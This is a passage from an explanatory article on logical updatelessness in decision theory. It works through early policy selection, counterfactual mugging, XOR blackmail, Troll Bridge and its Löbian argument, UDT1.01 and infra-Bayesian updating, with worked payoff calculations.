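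One reason for doubt is that the test checks only what happens to the agent itself. In a game against a copy, one model might have the copy do whatever the agent does, while another holds the copy's behavior fixed. Both models can correctly predict what the agent actually gets and still disagree about every other strategy. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* strengthens the test and adds a second, which compares putting an action into the model with conditioning on the agent taking that action. It proves the conjecture with these tests and some extra conditions.

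### Averaging over a sequence

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* compares strategies by their average results over all the problems so far. It assumes that the agent reliably knows what it would have got by following another strategy, so it sets aside the 5-and-10 problem. On each problem, the agent keeps its current strategy unless another on its finite list would have done better on average by more than a margin *ε*.

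The post proves that the agent's long-run average is at most *ε* below that of the best strategy on the list. The theorem requires that each strategy's average converge and that early mistakes eventually stop mattering. Once every average is within *ε*/4 of its limit, the agent switches only if the new strategy's current average is more than *ε* higher, so the new limit must be at least *ε*/2 higher than the old one. The list is finite, so this can happen only finitely many times. The agent then follows one strategy forever, and no other strategy's limit can be more than *ε* higher, because the agent would then switch again.

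If the averages are too hard to calculate, the agent can use a logical inductor's estimates and still have the same guarantee. The guarantee fails if one early choice affects every later problem. Suppose a machine would pay out on every problem after the first, but the agent breaks it on the first problem. A strategy that would have kept the machine intact still looks good, even though the agent can no longer collect the payments.

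For a logical coin, asymptotic decision theory uses the inductor's best current estimate for the present problem, so an agent that already knows the digit sees no gain from paying. The averaging agent also counts problems in which the digit was odd, so it pays. A discussion under the post describes this as pretending not to know which problem in the sequence it faces, rather than forgetting a particular fact.

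An averaging agent's choice therefore depends on which other problems are in the sequence. The share of problems with an even digit, *q*, replaces the early probability of "even" in the calculation, so paying is worth an average of 10,000(1 − *q*) − 100*q* dollars.

| Problems in the sequence | Average from paying | Average from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Every digit, half of them even | $4,950 | $0 |
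| Only the even digits | −$100 | $0 |
| Even digits in 199 cases out of 200 | −$49.50 | $0 |

An agent asked to pay because the 10,000th digit is even may be in any of these sequences. It faces the same request in each, but it pays only in the first. The post compares choosing a sequence to choosing a prior. It suggests using the broader sequence by default, but says a universal rule probably won't be found. An agent might be able to do well on several sequences at once if none contained another, but the sequence of all digits contains the sequence of even digits.

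In asymptotic decision theory, the problem's position determines how much experience the agent has had with its models and how strict the test has become. An agent facing one of the first problems may trust a model that it would reject later. It does not add the payoffs of other problems to the payoff of the one it faces.

Demski sees an advantage in early policy selection because it gives updateless-looking behavior without arbitrarily placing the problem in a sequence. It avoids averaging past payoffs, but the sequence still affects what the early state believes. Suppose problem *n* always uses the *n*th even digit of pi. Long before it computes the later digits, a logical inductor learns that every digit in this sequence is even, so a well-chosen early state will still refuse to pay.

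## Results on the standard test problems

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski tries early policy selection on a series of standard problems. His verdicts describe what the agent eventually does as its thinking time *n* grows. The agent passes the 5-and-10 problem easily because it explores. In most of the harder problems, the agent has to choose its policy before its inductor learns a particular fact.

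### Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

Omega asks the agent for $100 if a certain digit of pi is even. If the digit is odd, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid the $100 had it been even. Demski's agent ends up paying as long as its early state is sensible but can't yet compute the digit.

The failure is easy to miss if we look only at the rounds in which Omega asks for money, because an agent whose early state has computed the digit refuses and saves $100 each time. When the digit is odd, the agent gets nothing if Omega correctly judges that it would have refused after computing an even digit. Over 1,000 rounds with equal numbers of odd and even digits, this agent ends up with nothing, while an agent that pays when asked gains 500 × $10,000 − 500 × $100 = $4,950,000.

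### Agent Simulates Predictor

This version of Newcomb's problem comes from work on agents that act on proofs. The predictor reasons in a stronger formal system than the agent and can therefore prove what the agent will do. The agent has more computing power, so it can simulate the predictor to find out whether the opaque box is full. An agent that treats the result as settled takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so the agent gets only $1,000.

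For logical inductors, only computing time matters, because an inductor with enough time learns to trust stronger proof systems. Demski's version gives the agent *n* steps and the predictor *g*(*n*) steps, where *g*(*n*) is less than *n*. The agent can still work out exactly what the predictor expects. The predictor may be wrong at first, but if the agent settles on taking one box or both, the predictor eventually predicts correctly every time.

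Early policy selection does well if *f*(*n*) is small enough compared with *g*(*n*). The predictor then has time to run the calculation that selects the policy and respond to the result. The agent hasn't worked out the prediction when it chooses, so it can still treat the prediction as depending on its policy. For example, if *n* is 10¹² and the predictor has √*n* = 1,000,000 steps, an agent using the cube-root rule chooses its policy after 10,000 steps. If the agent instead worked out the prediction before choosing, the opaque box's contents would seem the same under every policy, and it would take both boxes.

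The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. Let *q* be the agent's probability of taking one box, and suppose the predictor has learned *q*. If it puts $1,000,000*q* in the opaque box, the agent gets an average of

1,000,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) dollars

and should always take one box. If the predictor instead puts in the full $1,000,000 whenever *q* is at least 95%, the agent does best by taking one box just over 95% of the time. It then gets the million and, in nearly 5% of rounds, another $1,000, for an average of about $1,000,050.

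### The robot that plants flowers

A designer wants a robot that plants flowers, but gives it an arbitrary utility function. The designer studies the robot's code and switches it on only if he predicts that it will plant flowers. The robot would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed.

Suppose existing gives the robot a utility of 10 and planting lowers its utility by 1. A policy of planting is worth 9, and a policy of not planting is worth 0 because the designer never switches on a robot that won't plant. But a robot that assumes it already exists values planting at 9 and not planting at 10, so it decides not to plant.

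Demski treats this as a version of Agent Simulates Predictor in which the robot's existence replaces the money. The robot plants flowers if *f* grows slowly enough that the early state still leaves open whether the designer switched the robot on. The utility function must also assign a value to worlds in which the robot never exists.

These conditions may be hard to meet. Demski points out that it might seem very reasonable to give the inductor axioms about the robot or data from its sensors, and the inductor could then infer that the robot exists before choosing a policy. If the inductor has this information from the first step, slowing *f* does not remove it. The robot therefore passes only if its designer withholds information that most working robots would have.

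### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, a predictor knows whether a rare disaster is about to strike the agent. It also predicts whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter that demands the money. It sends the letter if the disaster will happen or the agent would pay, but not both. Logicians call this condition "exclusive or", or XOR for short.

Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cost the agent $1,000,000.

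| Policy | Disaster (1%) | No disaster (99%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, −$1,000,000 | Letter, −$1,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, −$1,000,000 | No letter, $0 | −$10,000 |

The agent's policy affects when it gets letters but not how often disaster strikes. Paying therefore costs an average of $990 and prevents nothing.

An evidential agent that has updated on the letter pays anyway. Given the letter, paying implies that there is no disaster, so it appears to cost $1,000. Refusing implies that the disaster will happen, so it appears to cost $1,000,000.

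The problem takes some care to set up for a logical inductor. The agent must know that it has received the letter, so Demski adds the letter to the statements that the agent's inductor takes as proved. But the predictor must know how the agent would respond before deciding whether to send the letter, so Demski has the predictor watch a simulated copy of the agent that always sees the letter, even when the real agent doesn't.

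According to the early state, the chance of disaster is the same whichever way the copy responds, so the agent comes to refuse. This works only if the agent chooses its policy before the letter reaches its inductor. If the letter is already there after *f*(*n*) steps, the agent makes the same comparison as the evidential agent and pays.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski groups XOR blackmail with counterfactual mugging as problems that call for logical updatelessness. He groups Troll Bridge with the 5-and-10 problem because it depends on how an agent evaluates actions it doesn't take. Early policy selection was designed for problems in the first group, and it fails on Troll Bridge.

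### Troll Bridge

An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying is worth 5 and crossing safely is worth 10. A troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses only because it is exploring, and the agent gets 0. The bridge is safe if the agent crosses because it judges crossing to be the better policy.

The agent should cross. Suppose it explores in 1% of rounds and crosses in half of those. If it crosses in all the other rounds, it averages 0.99 × 10 + 0.005 × 5 + 0.005 × 0 = 9.925. If it stays in those rounds, it averages 0.99 × 5 + 0.005 × 5 + 0.005 × 0 = 4.975.

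An agent could fail because it starts out expecting crossing to go badly. It would then cross only when exploring, and the troll would destroy the bridge each time, confirming its expectation. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* gives an argument for a more serious failure, in which even an agent that starts out crossing eventually stops. Demski credits the ideas mainly to his colleague Sam Eisenstat.

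Let *B* be the material conditional "if the agent crosses on problem *n*, it gets 0". The argument applies when *n* is large enough that the early state's prices reflect short proofs about the bridge.

1. Suppose the inductor has a proof of *B* by step *f*(*n*).
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Either it is exploring, or the policy it judged best was to cross.
3. Given the proof of *B*, the early state values crossing at about 0, which is less than the 5 it would get by staying. The policy it judged best was therefore to stay, so the agent must be exploring.
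4. The troll destroys the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
5. So if *B* has a proof by step *f*(*n*), then *B* is true.
6. The agent can go through steps 1 to 5 itself. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove *B*.
7. Once the early state contains this proof, the agent stays where it is except when exploring.

From then on, *B* is true in every round. The agent crosses only when it explores, and the troll then destroys the bridge, so more experience can't correct the mistake. Demski wrote that he had not checked this sketch in detail but was fairly sure that early policy selection does not solve the problem.

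### Why a slower *f* does not help

Making *f* grow more slowly postpones the failure, but if *f* keeps growing, the early state eventually has enough steps to find the proof. Suppose the inductor needs a million steps. An agent using the cube-root rule has found the proof by *n* = 10¹⁸, while an agent using the base-10 logarithm can keep crossing until *n* reaches 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Counterfactual mugging differs from Troll Bridge because its digits can become harder to compute as *n* grows, so with a slow enough *f*, the agent can always choose its policy before it has computed them. In Troll Bridge, one argument covers every sufficiently large *n*, so the argument doesn't become harder to find as *n* grows.

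An agent could keep the proof out permanently by stopping *f* from growing. But its early beliefs would then never improve, and Demski's verdicts on the other problems all rely on those beliefs eventually becoming sensible.

### Whether the proof holds for a logical inductor

Paul Christiano doubted the argument in a comment on Demski's post. He warned that it requires great care about Löb's theorem and the meaning of "sufficiently large", and suggested considering a market in which a trader with 90% of the initial wealth trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that if the market's probability for a statement jumps to 100% as soon as the statement is proved, a proof that crossing is bad would eliminate this trader immediately. He expected the same result if the probability approached 100% quickly instead of jumping there, but agreed that the difference might block the proof.

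*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) follows up on this suggestion. In its version, crossing safely is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5, and the agent gets 0 if the troll destroys the bridge. It concludes that an agent probably stops crossing if it gives a statement 100% probability as soon as the statement is proved. It also finds a loophole that could make an agent built on the standard logical inductor fail.

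The loophole exists because the standard algorithm limits each trader's spending by scaling down orders that might lose more than the trader's budget. Once a statement has a proof, buying shares in it carries no risk, so a trader can buy any number of them. Suppose a rich trader has been betting that crossing is safe, and a proof appears that crossing leads to disaster. A trader with hardly any money can then place an enormous order for the proved statement and overwhelm the rich trader. A proof that crossing is bad therefore makes the agent stop crossing except when it explores, which is the implication that Löb's theorem needs.

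According to the post, the same loophole invalidates the argument in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, where Garrabrant uses a rich trader to argue that different logical inductors can settle on different amounts in the 5-and-10 problem. The post adds that the order in which proofs appear could probably lead any logical inductor to settle on either amount instead, so the problem would remain.

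To get the agent to cross, the post limits how many shares a trader can trade at once, even when the shares carry no risk. The market then also contains an "enforcer", a rich trader that buys shares in a safe crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents. It buys more as the price falls, and would spend all its money by 50.5 cents. As long as the enforcer has enough money, crossing looks better than staying, which is worth 0.5.

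The other traders can push the price down only by selling these shares to the enforcer. The bets lapse if the agent stays, but if it crosses, each share pays a dollar unless the agent was exploring. If 1% of crossings are exploratory, a share that costs the enforcer at most 51 cents pays an average of 99 cents, so the enforcer gains at least 48 cents per share on average. The other traders lose money on these sales, and since the enforcer is already much richer, they will probably never catch up with its wealth. A proof that crossing is bad would no longer be enough to stop the agent, so the Löbian argument fails.

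This result depends on several assumptions. News of safe crossings must not arrive more slowly than news of destroyed bridges, or the enforcer could run out of money while waiting for its winnings. The post also relies on a version of the "gambler's ruin" theorem, about players who keep making losing bets. It expresses extreme confidence that a suitable version exists but gives no proof.

The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit it by placing rapidly growing bets on statements that are already settled. The post reports that all the theorems in *Logical Induction* still hold for it, since their proofs use only traders with modest orders. But it calls the solution "custom-designed and horribly hacky" and predicts that a proper solution will not use exploration at all.

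The construction makes Demski's original argument look less general, since an agent can keep nearly all the useful properties of logical induction and still cross. But the designer has to include a rich trader that favors crossing. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski also objected to blocking the proof by letting an agent respond less strictly to logic. An agent's beliefs normally improve when they respect proofs more closely, but here the change would make its decisions much worse. He wanted either a principled reason for this exception or an agent that crosses while fully accepting whatever it has proved.

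### A troll that punishes bad logic

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) gives a version without exploration. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it collapses is worth −10. The agent looks for PA proofs of each action's utility and takes the action with the highest proved utility. If it finds no proofs, it stays.

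Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway. Its code allows this only if PA has also proved that crossing leads to something better. Together, these two results imply that the agent doesn't cross, so PA proves that it doesn't. But PA also proves that the agent crosses, because the agent's code can be verified in PA. PA is then inconsistent, and the troll destroys the bridge. Therefore, if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent doesn't cross.

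In the comments, Stuart Armstrong found a gap in the post's wording of this proof, which applies Löb's theorem under the assumption that the agent crosses. This step is not valid in general, because "*A* implies that if *B* is provable, then *B*" does not always give us "*A* implies *B*". We avoided the gap above by first supposing that *B* is provable, where *B* is the whole statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". This lets us apply the theorem without assuming that the agent crosses.

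Armstrong also objected that the agent's behavior depends on an arbitrary detail of its code, since the argument fails if the agent crosses when it finds no proofs. Demski replied that we can change the troll so that it also destroys the bridge when the agent crosses by default. He also found it worrying that such a detail could determine whether the agent reasons sensibly.

Another commenter doubted that the argument applies to agents with limited computing power, since such an agent can prove only finitely many statements and Löb's theorem is about systems like PA. Demski answered that Critch's version of the theorem covers proofs of limited length. He acknowledged that this requires further assumptions, because a limited search might not find the right proof.

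### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

One commenter argued that the agent's reasoning is sane. The agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system like PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the bridge would collapse. The discussion under *Pitfalls with Proofs* (2022), which retells the story with a robot called Rob, also connects the problem to Gödel's theorem.

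In *Troll Bridge*, Demski accepts that an agent that acts only on proofs can't safely cross a bridge whose safety depends on the agent's own consistency. But he objects to its reason for not crossing. The agent is sure that the bridge would collapse if it crossed, when he thinks it should be uncertain, and it reasons as if crossing could make Peano arithmetic inconsistent.

Demski compares this to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player rejects the move, reasoning that only bad players put their queen in danger and that a bad player would botch the checkmate. Demski thinks a player should work out what a move leads to before using it as evidence of being a bad player.

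The commenter replied that this kind of inference can be sensible. If a player's skill varies from day to day, a foolish-looking move may be good evidence that the next moves will be foolish too. Demski conceded this but maintained that the inference becomes circular when the move looks foolish only because the player would supposedly play badly after making it. He was willing to accept that the proof-based agent might be more like the sensible player than the circular one.

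His stronger case is an agent that uses probabilities. The agent gives probability 0 to anything it can disprove. It follows a form of the chicken rule, taking any action to which it gives probability 0, and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected utility. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

The Löbian argument works as before, and the agent becomes certain that crossing leads to −10. We can reduce the harm from a collapse to −0.000001, and it still refuses. If *p* is the probability of a collapse, crossing is then worth

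10(1 − *p*) − 0.000001*p*

which is positive unless *p* is above about 0.9999999. An agent that was merely unsure of its own logic would cross. The Löbian agent stays because it has stopped treating the collapse as a risk and regards it as certain.

Another commenter defended even this agent, arguing that its conclusion is a true statement about its own code and that anyone who saw it start to cross would be right to expect a collapse. Demski agreed that the statement was true but found it absurd for the agent to believe the bridge will collapse because it believes this. He also pointed out that the agent gets a poor result.

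Both sides can be right here, since "if I cross, the bridge collapses" can be true and still be a bad guide to action. The conditional is true because the agent would never cross for a good reason, and the agent refuses to cross because it has proved the conditional. The proof-based agent, which is not allowed to take risks, loses little by refusing. The probabilistic agent makes a mistake by its own standards, since it gives up 10 to avoid a negligible loss.

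Failing to cross counts less against an agent if nothing it could do would get it across. Demski contrasts the agent in Troll Bridge with a learning agent that explores but doesn't reason logically. A troll can stop this second agent from learning to cross, but if the agent starts with a high enough estimate of the value of crossing, it crosses regularly and does well. If a stricter troll punished every crossing that the agent's experience didn't already support, no agent could ever cross safely for the first time, and refusing would be right.

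### Possible ways across

Demski describes Troll Bridge as a catch-22. The chicken rule and exploration keep an agent from rejecting an action because of a spurious proof, but they also give the troll something to punish. Removing them would bring back the spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. He thinks the problem may be too hard, and that we may have to accept agents that fail it.

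A commenter suggested that the agent should stop thinking about the bridge before it finds the harmful proof. Demski replied that the agent would need to know which thoughts to avoid, which is the problem of logical updatelessness again. The proof is also short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its beliefs may not yet be sensible. Choosing *f* involves the same difficulty.

The commenter then proposed that the agent could return to an earlier state after finding the proof and avoid that line of thought. Demski objected that the earlier state would no longer be truly ignorant, because the agent might work out what it had been avoiding. Forgetting can also leave the agent worse off. Suppose Omega rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent discovers that Omega is doing this. An agent that makes the discovery and then forgets it still faces the punishment and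 no longer knows how to avoid it.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposes separating the value an agent gives to crossing from its expected utility conditional on crossing. His betting argument requires the two to agree in real situations. But they could differ within a supposition, and the Löbian argument depends on a supposition.

Suppose the agent values crossing at 10 and staying at 0, and its conditional expectations match these values. A proof that crossing leads to −10 would lower its conditional expectation for crossing, but the value it uses to decide could stay at 10. The agent could then still cross for a good reason, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. The existence of such a proof would therefore no longer imply that crossing leads to −10, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply, the agent never finds such a proof, and its two estimates for crossing stay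 equal.

A commenter tried to restore the argument with a troll that destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses despite a proof that crossing is bad. Demski replied that this troll punishes everyone who doesn't use the reasoning that leads to staying, so staying is no longer a mistake.

The proposal explains which step of the proof an agent could reject, but Demski had not built an agent that rejects it. He still needed rules to make the two estimates agree in the long run without forcing them to agree within every supposition. He also did not expect the proposal to help with counterfactual mugging, so even a complete version would have to work alongside something like early policy selection.

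The table gives the results for early policy selection with a standard logical inductor, assuming for Troll Bridge that Demski's proof sketch is correct.

| Problem | What the agent comes to do | Condition on *f* | Result if the agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin | Pays | The early state is sensible but can't compute the digit | Saves $100 when asked but misses the $10,000 |
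| Agent Simulates Predictor | Takes one box, always or just often enough to meet the predictor's cutoff | *f*(*n*) is sufficiently small compared with *g*(*n*) | Takes both boxes and gets $1,000 |
| Planting flowers | Plants | The early state can't yet tell that the robot exists | Would not plant, so the designer never switches it on |
| XOR blackmail | Refuses | The agent chooses its policy before the letter reaches its inductor | Pays and loses an average of $990 more |
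| Troll Bridge | Stops crossing, except when exploring | No *f* that keeps growing prevents this | Gets 5 for staying instead of 10 for crossing |

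## Whether later reasoning may revise the policy

In early policy selection, an agent that has thought very little locks in a policy for a later self that will have thought much more. The early self has good reason to do this in counterfactual mugging, because an agent that would refuse to pay Omega after seeing tails doesn't get the reward on heads. But the later self may also discover that the early self misunderstood the game. A good rule for revising the policy would let the later self correct such mistakes without letting it refuse to pay just because the coin landed tails.

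### The case for waiting

Suppose a farmer must plant rice or millet, and the year is equally likely to be wet or dry.

| Choice | Wet year | Dry year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Millet | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Wait, then plant the better crop | 10 | 6 | 8 |

A farmer who chooses now gets an average of 5 from either crop, while one who can wait to see the weather gets 8. More generally, let *x* be what the agent will learn and *u*(*a*, *x*) the value of taking action *a* when *x* is true. Then

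maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *x*)] ≤ E[maxₐ *u*(*a*, *x*)]

The maximum of an expectation never exceeds the expectation of the maximum, because an agent that waits can still take the action it would have taken without waiting.

The farmer could also get 8 by deciding in advance to plant rice if the year is wet and millet if it is dry. Waiting is better than fixing a single action, but no better than a policy that has the right response to everything the farmer might learn. Waiting has an advantage when the farmer learns something the policy didn't allow for, such as a new pest that eats millet.

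Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, a series of posts on updateless choice with limited computing power, applies the inequality to an agent that is deciding whether to keep thinking. Let V₀(*a*) be the value the agent now gives to committing to *a*, V₁(*a*) the value it will give to *a* if it waits, and E₀ its present expectation. Then

maxₐ V₀(*a*) ≤ maxₐ E₀[V₁(*a*)] ≤ E₀[maxₐ V₁(*a*)]

The second step is the farmer's inequality. The first step assumes that V₀(*a*) ≤ E₀[V₁(*a*)] for every action, meaning that acting now is worth no more than the early self expects the later estimate to be. Diffractor says that, given this and some further assumptions, logical inductors come to favor thinking longer before they decide.

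The assumption fails against an opponent who can see what the agent commits to now but can't work out what it will decide later. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. Suppose the agent gets 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only the agent swerves and −10 if they crash. The opponent swerves if it sees that the agent has already committed to driving straight, and otherwise drives straight.

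Committing to dare is worth 0 now. If the agent waits, the opponent dares, and the agent then values daring at −10 and swerving at −1. It swerves and ends up 1 worse off than if it had committed, even though it knows more. An opponent that dares if the agent waits therefore gives the agent a reason to commit before it has thought carefully.

The assumption also fails if the early self expects the later estimates to be wrong. In counterfactual mugging, the early self can foresee that a later self that updates on seeing tails will ignore the money that a policy of paying earns when the coin lands heads. The early self may trust the later self to judge how reliable Omega is, but not to decide whether to pay.

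### Delegating to a more capable self

In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Scott Garrabrant describes the relationship between the two selves as a case of robust delegation. Robust delegation, which he first called "subagent alignment", is the problem of how a limited agent can get a more powerful one to do what it wants. The limited agent starts out in control because it designs the other agent, but it may struggle to keep that control. The limited agent is usually a person and the powerful one an AI, but Garrabrant applies the idea to a single agent at different times.

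The early self has little to delegate when it is uncertain only about an ordinary coin flip. It can choose a response to each outcome in advance, and later selves can follow those choices without further reasoning.

An agent that also learns by calculating can't write down a response to every result it might reach, so it has to choose a program that will do reasoning it cannot yet do. Garrabrant argues that this is why being updateless about calculations is much harder, since the agent must hand control to something more powerful that it does not understand.

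He concludes that a reflectively consistent agent needs a single center of control for its whole life, simple enough for the early self to follow. The late self must use all its extra ability to serve that center. A fixed table meets this requirement easily, but a program that thinks for itself meets it only if the early self has reason to trust conclusions it can't check.

Demski and colleagues study such trust through tiling theorems, which give conditions under which an agent would choose successors that reason as it does. They also apply these theorems to trust between separate agents, including people's trust in AI systems and an AI's willingness to let people act for themselves. The comparison with delegation is imperfect because a separate agent may have different goals. Two selves with the same utility function can disagree only about what is true or which branches should count.

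### Observations that no plan covers

Diffractor defines an observation as any data that affects what the agent does. An observation is plannable if the agent can decide in advance how to respond to it, and unplanned if the agent can't or didn't. What the agent sees and hears is usually plannable. The estimates it uses to choose a policy are unplanned.

For example, an agent choosing a policy about revealing secrets needs to estimate how that policy will affect what other people tell it. A different estimate might lead to a different policy, so the estimate counts as an observation. But the policy specifies only what to do when someone asks for a secret, not what to do given each possible estimate.

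Selecting a policy early lets the agent plan for the late state, because each program it can choose specifies a response to every late state. But the agent does not plan the early state's estimates of how much those programs are worth.

The agent could try to plan for these estimates too, by adding a row to the table for each one. Suppose one row applies when the agent estimates that an action would raise its utility by 0.03, and another when it estimates that the action would lower its utility by 0.02. To fill in the first row, the agent must estimate how its action there would affect worlds in which the second row applies. This new estimate has no row either, and adding one requires still more estimates, so the agent always reacts to some of its beliefs without having planned how.

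Diffractor therefore looks for a good way for an agent to respond to information it did not plan for. Using this information should serve the agent at least as well as committing to an action in advance and ignoring the information, because otherwise the agent would have reason to regret being able to think.

### Whose beliefs to use

UDT1.01 mainly looks for small improvements to the agent's policy. The agent starts with a guess about its own overall policy. For each action available in its present situation, it calculates how much expected utility would rise if it became slightly more likely to take that action. It then takes the action that gives the greatest rise.

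Diffractor illustrates the method with an agent that can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. The monster is prepared, and wins, with a probability equal to the agent's own probability *p* of fighting. The agent's expected utility is

*p*(1 − *p*) + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.5*p* − *p*²

This is highest at *p* = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. The slope is 0.5 − 2*p*, so an agent fights if it believes *p* is below 1/4 and takes the safe reward if it believes *p* is above 1/4. If a logical inductor supplies the belief, that belief can't settle far from 1/4 without being wrong, so the agent should end up fighting about a quarter of the time.

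UDT1.01 calculates the rise in expected utility by adding four kinds of terms, and it does not use the same beliefs for all of them.

| Term | What it counts | Whose beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Effects on the future | Its present beliefs |
| Retrocausal | Effects on the past, through a prediction of the action | Those of the past self that the prediction affects |
| Acausal | Effects on branches that did not occur | Those of the latest self that did not know which branch would occur |
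| Correction | The special power of early commitments, which the later self would leave out | Those of the past self that expected this mistake |

Handing over $100 in counterfactual mugging has a causal cost. The benefit is acausal, since Omega pays if the coin lands heads, so the agent values that benefit by what it believed just before learning how the coin landed. An effect is retrocausal when, for example, a driver rescues a hitchhiker from the desert only after predicting that the hitchhiker will pay $10,000 in town. Once in town, the hitchhiker should value the payment by what they believed in the desert. The correction covers cases like the game of Chicken above. Diffractor hadn't expected to need it, but it came out of the derivation.

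Diffractor considers four other selves whose beliefs the agent might use for effects on the past and on other branches:

- A self in another branch has no way to bind the agent, and its beliefs may not even be defined. There is no fact about what the agent would believe if the digits of pi were different.
- The agent doesn't yet have access to the beliefs of a future self.
- A more recent past self already knows what happened, so it sees no reason to care about the alternative.
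- A more distant past self would rather wait and let a better-informed self make the commitment.

The remaining choice is the agent's most recent self that could still make the commitment and hadn't yet seen its effects. Early policy selection instead uses one early state for every question. If the agent learned about Omega after 1,000 steps and computed the digit after 100,000, UDT1.01 can use everything the agent learned in between.

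Deferring to the latest self that did not know the answer works less well when the agent learns the answer gradually. In the mugging that depends on whether a 100-digit number is prime, each new clue can change the agent's choice. The latest self that did not know could be the one just before the final test, but an earlier self would object that this one already knew too much.

Past commitments in UDT1.01 carry a weight, and the agent can override them if it discovers that more is at stake than its past self imagined. Suppose an agent facing Nesov's mugging learns that it needs the $100 for urgent medicine. A policy of paying on tails would earn $10,000 on heads, which was equally likely, so the agent should still pay unless going without the medicine would be worse for it than losing $10,000. The later self can correct the early self's estimate of the harm from paying, but it can't set the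 benefit on heads to zero just because the coin landed tails.

Diffractor claims that UDT1.01 is optimal in the sense that, whatever mixture of algorithms the agent might use in some situation, giving a small share of the decision to UDT1.01 does at least as well as giving that share to any other algorithm. If this is true of every mixture, the agent can keep increasing UDT1.01's share until it uses nothing else.

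The claim covers only small changes, so an agent that follows UDT1.01 can still miss a much better policy. In the earlier example, two people in separate rooms get $100 each if both press button 1 and $200 each if both press button 2. Let *p* be the probability that each presses button 2. Their expected payoff is 100(1 − *p*)² + 200*p*², which falls as *p* rises from 0 to 1/3. If they expect *p* to be below 1/3, they both press button 1 and miss the higher payoff. Diffractor expects such traps to matter less in practice when a policy can be changed in many ways, but this is a hope based on how similar methods perform elsewhere.

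Diffractor also admits that the proof needs worryingly strong assumptions. In every situation, the agent must have estimates of its expected utility, its behavior in other situations, and how its actions in one situation affect what happens in another. A logical inductor would be the natural source of these estimates, but Diffractor couldn't simply use one. One obstacle, according to *UDT1.01*, is that an ordinary inductor can't assign a probability to one statement without working out the probabilities of others.

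### An update that keeps the other branches

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework developed by Vanessa Kosoy, has an update rule under which the later agent always agrees with the earlier one. The agent considers a set of possible environments and chooses the policy that does best in the worst of them. It therefore tries to maximize

minₑ E[*U* | *e*, *s*]

where *e* is an environment and *s* is a policy. Interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that the framework solves problems such as Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, for which others had invented updateless decision theory without fully formalizing it.

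The worst environment can depend on the agent's whole policy, even though each environment responds only to the actions the agent actually takes. We can therefore represent a reliable predictor by including one environment for each prediction and giving the agent an enormous reward whenever the prediction is wrong. An environment with a false prediction is then never the worst one, so only accurate predictions affect the agent's choice.

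In Newcomb's problem, the worst case for taking one box is then that the opaque box is full, and the agent gets $1,000,000. The worst case for taking both is that the opaque box is empty, and the agent gets $1,000. So the agent takes one box. Without the enormous reward, the opaque box could be empty whatever the agent did, so the worst cases would be $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, and the agent would take both.

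Ordinary updating on a history *h* keeps only what happens from that point on. The infra-Bayesian update keeps three things for each environment:

- *λ*, the probability of reaching *h*;
- the environment from *h* onward, updated in the usual way;
- *b*, the probability of not reaching *h* multiplied by the expected utility in that case.

The agent then values a response to *h* at

*λ* · E[*U* | *h*] + *b*

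This is the expected utility of the whole policy, split into the part where *h* happens and the part where it doesn't. The later agent maximizes the same quantity as the earlier one, so they agree about what to do.

For counterfactual mugging, we need one environment in which Omega predicts payment and another in which it predicts refusal. After the coin lands tails, *λ* is 0.5 in both.

| Environment | *b* | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
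|---|---|---|---|
| Omega predicts payment | $5,000 | 0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950 | Enormous |
| Omega predicts refusal | $0 | Enormous | $0 |
| Worst case | | $4,950 | $0 |

The agent pays even though it has updated on tails. If it had dropped *λ* and *b*, it would have compared −$100 with $0 and refused.

To calculate *λ* and *b*, the agent must know how it behaves in histories that never reach *h*, but it doesn't need to know what it will do after *h*. The environment from *h* onward, *λ* and *b* correspond respectively to the terms for causal, retrocausal and acausal effects in UDT1.01.

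The rule keeps the early and later selves in agreement only if both accept the same set of environments. If a later calculation shows that the early self described the game wrongly, the old value of *b* may be wrong too. With infra-Bayesianism, an agent can learn from observations without abandoning its earlier plans, but the update rule does not determine what the agent should do when it learns that those plans were based on a mistake.

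### How many beliefs the agent needs

Diffractor uses the infra-Bayesian rule to reduce the number of beliefs UDT1.01 requires. With *m* possible observations at each step and *n* steps, the agent may have to act in roughly *m*ⁿ situations.

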